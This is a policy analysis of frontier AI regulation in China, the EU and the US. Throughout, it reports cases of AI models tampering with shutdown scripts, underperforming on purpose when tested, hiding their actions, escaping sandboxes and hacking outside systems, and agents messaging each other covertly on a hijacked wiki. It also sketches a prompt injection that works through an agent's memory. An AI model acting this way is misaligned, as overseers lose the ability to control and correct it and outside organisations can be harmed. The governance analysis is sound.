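A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after an order to shut down by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Models also broke out of test environments and into real computer systems to get better scores. The last example fits the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026, though TC260 names no company.

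Where this passage appears in the framework could matter in practice. Version 1.0 classed loss of control as a derivative risk, alongside unemployment and electricity use, which no single company could do much about. But a model that tampers with its shutdown script has a technical fault, which its developer can look for before release. TC260 also still mentions escape from human control among the derivative risks.

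TC260 devotes a section to agents, listing faults in their permissions, planning, tools and memory. Suppose a company lets an agent read its email and make payments. A stranger could send a message with a hidden instruction, which the agent might store in its memory and follow weeks later. To find the cause, engineers would then have to search the agent's memory as well as that day's inputs. TC260 also devotes a section to robots, partly because one machine's failure can spread through a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles.

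TC260 distinguishes cyberattacks by people who misuse AI from those that AI agents launch without being told to. In the second case, an agent breaks into another system as a means to a legitimate goal. TC260 says this could cause widespread incidents without warning.

Alongside frontier risks, TC260 lists foreign export controls that cut off chips, software and services. In the framework's opening principles, it makes innovation the "first priority". On the same pages, it calls for research on common rules for "catastrophic risks" and repeats much of Xi's July formula on monitoring, warning, response and human control.

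CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, says that under the framework companies should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal and be able to detect, trace and deal with problems. Li Yangchun, of a state cyberspace research institute that helped draft the framework, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

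Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, told state television that China still needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Without that testing, self-assessment matters more than it should, at least for now.

### How the guidance could become binding

Version 3.0 is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. But Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), called it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought version 2.0 might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

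The grading system shows how this could happen. In version 2.0, TC260 proposed grading AI by its setting, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. It then invited experts to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a report by a European standards project in China. If the draft became a recommended standard, the CAC could ask for a company's grade during registration, much as it now asks for test results. The State Council could also make the standard mandatory, or the planned AI law could attach duties to the higher grades.

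Two of the three factors, setting and scale, concern how a model is used, so the grades may not suit frontier models very well. A model that only its developer can use might score low on scale and have no public setting, even if its hacking ability were the best in the country. How well the grades work for such a model would depend largely on whether intelligence alone could put it in the top level.

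Standards for agents may arrive sooner. A TC260 report proposed eight, on subjects such as security testing and cooperation between agents, with six planned for the next one to two years. The report mostly covers data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, but AI Safety in China found that it also covers limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. AI Safety in China expected a general framework standard to come first.

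In May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT also issued joint guidelines on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes them as the first Chinese policy to treat agents as a subject of governance in their own right. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour, and at recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines are "implementation opinions" and are not binding, although Reuters described these provisions as requirements.

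Frontier risks may be dropped when the framework is turned into standards, as the passage on long-term risks was from the generative AI standard. Standards on agents may fare better, because companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to stop them from deleting customers' files.

### How seriously do officials take loss of control?

Other officials and state bodies raised the subject in 2026. Concordia AI reported on 10 September that the CAC had flagged loss of control and biological risks from AI. This matters because the CAC runs the registration system, which does not test for either risk.

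In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Party's theory journal Qiushi, went further and warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay creates no duties for companies, but it shows Party officials that they can discuss the subject without seeming eccentric.

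China's leaders had probably heard the argument before. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned about loss of control from self-improving AI at a conference that summer, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. It is unclear whether Zheng told the Politburo the same thing, because the official summary covers only Xi's remarks.

A scholar writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* noted Xi's first known reference specifically to loss of control of AI, but did not think it showed concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it, which is the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended. The forum found one possible sign of that concern in Xi's distinction between inherent and derivative risks, the terms TC260 uses. Version 3.0 makes this reading somewhat more plausible because it counts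 deceptive models among the inherent risks.

A state-affiliated think tank, apparently the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), was less worried. It accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered this unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

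The ranking is reasonable if governments can prepare quickly once the danger gets closer, but less convincing if they first need to train testers, write standards and pass a law, all of which take years. The report also predates the escapes of summer 2026, which were much smaller than the catastrophe the think tank had in mind but make its judgment of "not soon" harder to defend.

CAICT has since added a section on frontier safety to its safety benchmark. The new version, published in February 2026, covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. However, CAICT may not report results on all of these topics. The old benchmark already had topics such as "appeal for power", but an update in May 2025 reported only how often models made things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research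 Report (CAICT 2025)*.

China's response to American warnings was hostile. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, the foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). This reaction contradicts the Qiushi essay less than it might seem to, because a government can believe that AI is dangerous and still suspect that a pause proposed by the leading country would preserve that country's lead. But the reaction suggests that concern about loss of control will lead Beijing to adopt testing and emergency plans long before it limits development.

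### Tests of Chinese models

In its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that models' safeguards against misuse were improving while their safety against loss of control had stagnated. This may be because teaching a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents is close to what Chinese companies already do for political questions, whereas getting an AI agent to accept an order to stop halfway through a long task is a different problem.

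In August, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. The case is evidence that such behaviour is not limited to American models. A month later, TC260 included similar cases in version 3.0 of the framework.

Chinese developers have begun to respond. In October, Concordia reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. It also described DeepSeek's work against reward hacking by agents, in which an AI scores well without doing the task properly. These are signs of activity more than proof of safety, since a new department may have few staff or no real influence over releases.

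DeepSeek has gone furthest in putting its policy in writing. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A year earlier, none of the three Chinese companies that had promised such policies at the Seoul summit had produced one. Most of DeepSeek's policy, as ChinaTechNews describes it, concerns when to let people download a model. The policy also refers to "red lines" from a risk management framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

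### Why nobody can recall a released model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter questions, watch for suspicious users, fix faults quickly or switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy without the filters. Users can also train a copy a little further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer can publish a safer version later but cannot make anyone install it.

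In version 3.0, TC260 acknowledges that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that developers cannot repair every copy. In the same paragraph it criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit them and users cannot adjust their safety rules. Beijing could therefore cite the framework to support a policy for or against open models.

In a Concordia test from late November, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12 per cent of the time with the provider's safeguards on and 40 per cent of the time with them off. Even 12 per cent would be far too high for an agent in charge of anything important. Downloaded copies normally run without those safeguards, so the 40 per cent figure is more relevant for open weights.

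Hall (2026) argues in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that open models expose the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. However strictly American companies restrict their own chatbots, users who dislike the restrictions can download a Chinese model.

### What Beijing gains from open models

The gains from open models are considerable. Xinhua's commentary *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026) reports that the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models, were all Chinese in July 2026. Airbnb and Pinterest use Chinese models, and developers in poorer countries can adapt them to local languages and keep their data at home. This use abroad gives Beijing influence that it would lose if Chinese companies closed their models.

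Another argument for openness is security, since defenders can study and modify an open model and use it without a foreign company's permission. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Z.ai's models have found more than 2,400 security flaws by the company's count, including some in the Linux kernel, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

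Attackers get the same tool. Axios also reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Defenders have to patch every machine because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Large technology companies may gain more than they lose from open models that are good at hacking, but a county hospital with old computers may not.

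Observers have been predicting a Chinese crackdown on open weights since early 2025. In July 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported policy analysts' warnings that regulation might soon change because Chinese open models were catching up with the frontier. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) is more cautious, arguing that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance development and security in this case, though Chinese policy has long insisted on both.

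The Chinese government encourages open models in speeches, but TC260 warns about them in its guidance. No Chinese rule described so far requires companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights, so companies seem to have had to decide for themselves.

### Staged releases and export controls

Z.ai faced that decision in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at hacking as the American models. The company held back the weights at first because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Concordia called this a staged release.

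Delaying the release of a model's weights gives defenders time to fix flaws the model could exploit. Suppose a model can find 50 unknown flaws in a common web server. If the developer offers only a monitored service for two months, it can report the flaws and block suspicious users while engineers write the fixes. When the weights are released, the model is just as capable but has fewer easy targets. The same delay would do little against biological misuse, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in two months, and it would not change how a model behaves when someone tries to shut it down.

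DeepSeek's new policy turns a similar idea into a standing procedure. A model needs separate approvals for online use and for release as open weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model available and the leading closed models.

The comparison with other open models is sensible because if people can already download a model with the same dangerous skill, another one adds little risk. But if every company reasons this way, each release makes the next easier to justify, and overall risk can rise without any single decision looking reckless. A fixed limit on certain abilities, such as guiding a beginner through making a virus, would avoid this. The red lines in DeepSeek's policy could set such limits if the company applies them regardless of what its competitors have released.

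In October 2026 China introduced new export controls on AI. Export law could in principle stop open releases altogether, because people abroad can download any file posted on a public website. Concordia concluded on 29 October that the new controls were "not the end of open weight". On 27 November, People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) praised Moonshot's recent release of the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the world's largest open model by number of parameters. This supports Concordia's conclusion, since the Party's newspaper would be unlikely to praise a release that the government meant to forbid.

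## The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models

TC260 recommends that Chinese developers look for dangerous behaviour in their models, while European law requires this for the most capable models. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, and its strictest rules apply to "general-purpose models with systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

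The rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. According to the European Commission's FAQ (2024), this includes supplying a model for free as part of a commercial activity. A Chinese company that lets Europeans download its weights would therefore normally have to comply. Free, open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they carry systemic risk.

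### Which models count

Under the Act, systemic risk comes from a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Finally, the risk must be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model.

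Nobody can measure high-impact capabilities directly, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, that is, single additions or multiplications. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so the notice may be due before training has finished.

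The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces the criteria, which include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and private users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

A company can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. According to Taylor Wessing, a law firm, it has to show that its model's particular characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. It might argue, for example, that the model is far weaker than its rivals despite the great deal of computing power used to train it. The Act treats successful challenges as exceptional. If the Commission has designated a model itself, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons.

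### Estimating training compute

A common rule of thumb for training compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training would take an estimated 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the threshold. If the company uses 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second, it will pass the threshold on day 29 and finish on day 53.

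A second company trains a model with a trillion parameters on the same data, but the model uses only 40 billion of them for each token. Large Chinese open models often work this way. The estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24, about a third of the threshold, although the model has five times as many parameters as the first. The presumption would apply only after the company used another 6.4 × 10^24 operations on further training, for example on coding tasks.

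Compute is a rough guide to danger. Its main advantage is that a company can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. The Commission can change the threshold as the technology develops, and it can also apply the rules to an efficient model just below the threshold by designating it.

### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties:

- **Evaluation.** They must test the model by up-to-date methods, including red-teaming.
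- **Risk mitigation.** They must assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
- **Incident reporting.** They must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay".
- **Cybersecurity.** They must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The duties in Article 55 are much broader than the Chinese registration standard and much less precise. The article contains no figures, so a company could not tell from it alone how many tests are enough or when a report is late.

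The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A model that secretly copied itself to an outside server might not yet have caused any of these.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains many of the missing details. Independent experts wrote it, and companies can choose whether to sign. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

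Signatories must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Providers must also look for other systemic risks their model might pose. The European list consists mostly of dangerous capabilities, unlike the Chinese registration standard.

A signatory first writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and states which ones it will accept. In biology, a model might reach one of these levels if it can guide a beginner through making a known virus. The company runs lighter tests at chosen points during development and a full assessment before release. If the model reaches an unacceptable level, the company has to add safeguards, delay the release or withhold the model.

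Before placing the model on the market, the company must also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards (ALLAI, 2025). It has to name the kinds of attacker it is protecting the model against, including outside criminals and the company's own staff.

The Code also sets a deadline for each kind of harm, which runs from the time the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
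|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of a model's weights by an intruder or by the model itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

After that, the company must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk. The European deadlines give companies more time to find out what happened than the four hours most get in China, but the AI Office may be of little use in an emergency if it hears about an attack on the fifth day.

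The time limit also starts only when the developer learns of the incident. If criminals used a model to write the software that shut down a hospital, its developer might not find out for months.

The Commission has published a reporting template. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, the Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing, though it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

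### Who signed, and what signing changes

The Commission's first list of the Code's signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral, but no major Chinese developer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that went far beyond the Act, ITPro reported.

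Meta still has to obey Article 55. Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, notes that signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other companies must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

Signing a code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, which would require regulators to assume that it was complying until someone proved otherwise. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and granting no such presumption. This description appears in one of the introductory recitals that explain the law. Some early accounts, including one by CSET, had said that signatories would receive the presumption.

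### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission can require a company to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

It can then ask the company to comply with the rules, add safeguards, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. These powers would work well against a model that runs only on the company's own servers but, like a Chinese order, would not affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

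The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. For one with a turnover of €200 million, 3 per cent would be €6 million, so the maximum would be €15 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the substantive rules or for giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order to fix a problem.

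The Commission appears to have used only the mildest of these powers so far. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that by late September 2026 it had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. The Commission asked how they protect their models from security threats, let outsiders test the models and monitor them after release. Separately, it pressed companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

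### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The inquiries concern two cases from the summer of 2026: OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three organisations. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to the news site Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on a different incident in May involving RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm researchers' claims that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

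News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki and passed messages to one another there. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, relying on Reuters, reported that a Commission spokesman had confirmed receiving a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) stated that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both accounts seem to be based on the same remarks, in which the spokesman warned companies that incident reports are "not just a tick-box".

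Whether OpenAI broke the rules in these cases depends partly on what counts as serious. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The wiki incident is hard to classify because the agents did something nobody intended, but nobody has shown that they stole anything or caused measurable harm. The Code has no obvious deadline for such a case, although such a case could be a better warning of loss of control than an ordinary data theft.

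On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced in Dublin that the AI Office had sent information requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed closely match those of the September requests to more than 30 providers, so the inquiries may not be entirely separate.

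Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. A formal case would be the first serious test of the new powers. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, and neither company was under formal investigation as of 6 December.

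### Does the Act cover a model before release?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act did not apply to the tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototypes before that point. OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it never released.

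The structure of the Act supports this argument. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it to Soares as product legislation, built around placing things on the market and putting them into service. An accident while a developer tests an unreleased model is like a carmaker crashing an experimental car on its own track, because neither company has put the product on the market.

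The Commission takes a wider view. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 supports this view because it explicitly covers risks from a model's development. It would be odd to make a company reduce those risks but let it ignore them until release. But the companies could reply that the article covers flaws that arise in development and reach the public later.

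The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported in September that it was unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test. The Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. A test that was supposed to stay inside a sandbox fits this definition poorly, even though the hacked companies were real.

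The Commission could also argue that the Act covers a company whose agents already do daily work for its staff, even before any public launch. In its 2024 answers, it explained that building a model into a system and putting that system into service counts as placing the model on the market. Purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. However, the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use in the EU, so a laboratory that ran its agents only in California would have a fairly strong defence.

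The Commission may find it easier to build a case on models that were already on sale. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the Hugging Face attackers as agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. If OpenAI was offering Sol in Europe at the time, the Commission could ask whether its risk assessment for Sol had covered this kind of test. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

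The companies' reading is probably stronger for a model that no European customer has ever used, while the Commission's is probably stronger for one already on the market. A court may have to decide. Until then, the power to restrict or recall a model is of little use when the model is not for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also pointed out that a company can announce that it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has solved the problem.

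MLex reported calls to update the Act for models still in testing. The Commission has resisted, and a spokesperson said in September that it already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. If the law did change, legislators could keep the research exemption only for models below the compute threshold, which would leave university laboratories and most start-ups free to experiment.

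### What the 2026 simplification package delayed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted on 8 July 2026 as part of an EU effort to reduce the burden of its digital rules, mainly delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so a very powerful general-purpose model may not be in this category even though an ordinary program that ranks job applicants can be.

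| Rules | Before the package | After it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and exam marking | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | No change |

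Legislators said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not change Articles 51 to 55, which cover the most capable models, so news that Europe had "delayed the AI Act" was largely irrelevant to frontier risk.

They did change some related rules. The Commission can no longer make the Code binding by approving it in a separate legal act, and must instead publish an assessment of whether the Code is adequate. The AI Office also became the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For a chatbot like ChatGPT, this puts the model and the product under one regulator instead of up to 28.

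### Too slow and too expensive?

Companies complain that the rules cost too much and slow them down. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* finds that the Code imposes extensive obligations, including rules on audits and responsibilities that may conflict with companies' existing practices. It also finds some points unclear, such as the criteria for reporting serious incidents. A company could therefore spend a lot on compliance and still be unsure whether it had met the requirements.

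How much the cost matters depends on the company. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about seven million chip-hours, or $14 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. Ten safety specialists at $200,000 a year would add a seventh to this bill, which is a real burden for a start-up but hardly noticeable for Google. As chips improve, the same run will get cheaper, and smaller companies will start to cross the threshold. That is a good reason to raise the threshold from time to time, but not to drop the duties for companies at the frontier.

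The complaint about speed is weaker. Europe has no equivalent of the Chinese filing number, so a developer of a general-purpose model sends in its report and can launch without waiting for approval. Any check by the Commission comes afterwards. The tests still cause some delay, but a developer that takes frontier risks seriously would have to do most of them anyway.

### Companies that mark their own work

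Critics have the opposite worry, that a company under pressure to match a competitor's launch could set its limits just above what its new model can do. Under the Code, the company writes the framework, sets the levels of risk, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable.

The Code has some protection against this. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators unless they cannot find any or the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe. The AI Office receives the company's report and can question it, run its own tests and punish false information. But it might never test a given model, unlike the Chinese officials who handle registration.

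How useful this power is depends on the AI Office's staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately. The legislators behind the July package apparently agreed, since they required adequate resources and called for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, though they did not set a staff number or a budget.

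Self-reporting is a harder problem, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI systems break out. Outside researchers made the wiki and RubyGems incidents public. The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring signatories to monitor the press, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. The AI Office could also monitor those sources itself without any change to the law.

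## U.S. executive action and the state laws beside it

American federal officials have no powers over frontier models comparable to the European Commission's. Congress has not required developers to test such models or report incidents, so federal policy consists mostly of presidential orders and voluntary agreements. The binding rules come from three states. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027.

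An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can impose duties on companies only where Congress has given the president or an agency that power, and a later president can revoke it by signing another order.

### The 2023 order and its revocation

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to a federal rule for frontier developers. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The 10,000 chips in the European example would need about 290 days to perform that many operations. Probably no model had reached the threshold when Biden signed the order. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

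A company that was training such a model, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the ownership and protection of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests. The company did not need permission to continue, and it did not have to hold the model back if the test results were bad.

The legal basis for these reports was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from companies about industries that matter to national defence. Opponents argued that Congress had never meant the Act for routine oversight of software. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but had not finalised it when Donald Trump returned to office.

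Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of the federal code. The law firm Linklaters took this as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation. A finished Commerce Department rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal, take public comments and give reasons.

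### The Action Plan and the order against state laws

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 recommendations for speeding up AI development, building data centres and exporting American technology. In a few of them, it asked agencies to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks and weapons, and to include AI failures in their emergency plans. It also encouraged open-weight models, as Beijing does. The plan placed no duties on developers, and a later administration could ignore it.

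The administration also wanted federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress was reluctant, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Trump then tried to weaken the state laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money.

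This order bound federal agencies but could not by itself cancel a state law, so California's frontier AI law took effect three weeks later as planned. A later president could disband the task force and drop its lawsuits, though any court ruling against a state law would remain.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much of the government's technical work on frontier models. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

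CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers and focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It cannot require developers to submit a model or stop them from releasing one. CAISI had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI before June 2026, according to Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, quoted in CPO Magazine.

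CAISI continued after the 2023 order's reporting duty ended. The new administration could use CAISI's testers for its own purposes, and companies could learn about flaws without risking a fine. But a commerce secretary could close CAISI or cut its staff, and any developer could decline to renew its agreement.

### The June 2026 order

The administration became more interested in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* recalls that officials who had seemed opposed to restrictions then began saying some regulation might be prudent.

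Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other industry leaders had called the president. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other partners, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

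The final period was 30 days. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured both the shorter period and a voluntary scheme, while others wanted a mandatory one (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as otherwise nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May.

Trump signed it on 2 June. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a scheme with these steps:

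1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities.
2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

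If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 May, the government could start testing on 30 January. If its testers found in February that the model could shut down a regional power grid, they could warn the developer and ask it to wait. They could not require it to, because the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

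Informal pressure may still matter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The June order does not support this as a description of the law, but it is more plausible as a description of practice, because a company that wants federal contracts may find it hard to refuse a request from the NSA. However, informal pressure leaves little record and gives the company no clear standard to meet and no decision to appeal.

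The scheme also covers only part of frontier risk. A model that was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it could guide a beginner through making a biological virus or resisted shutdown.

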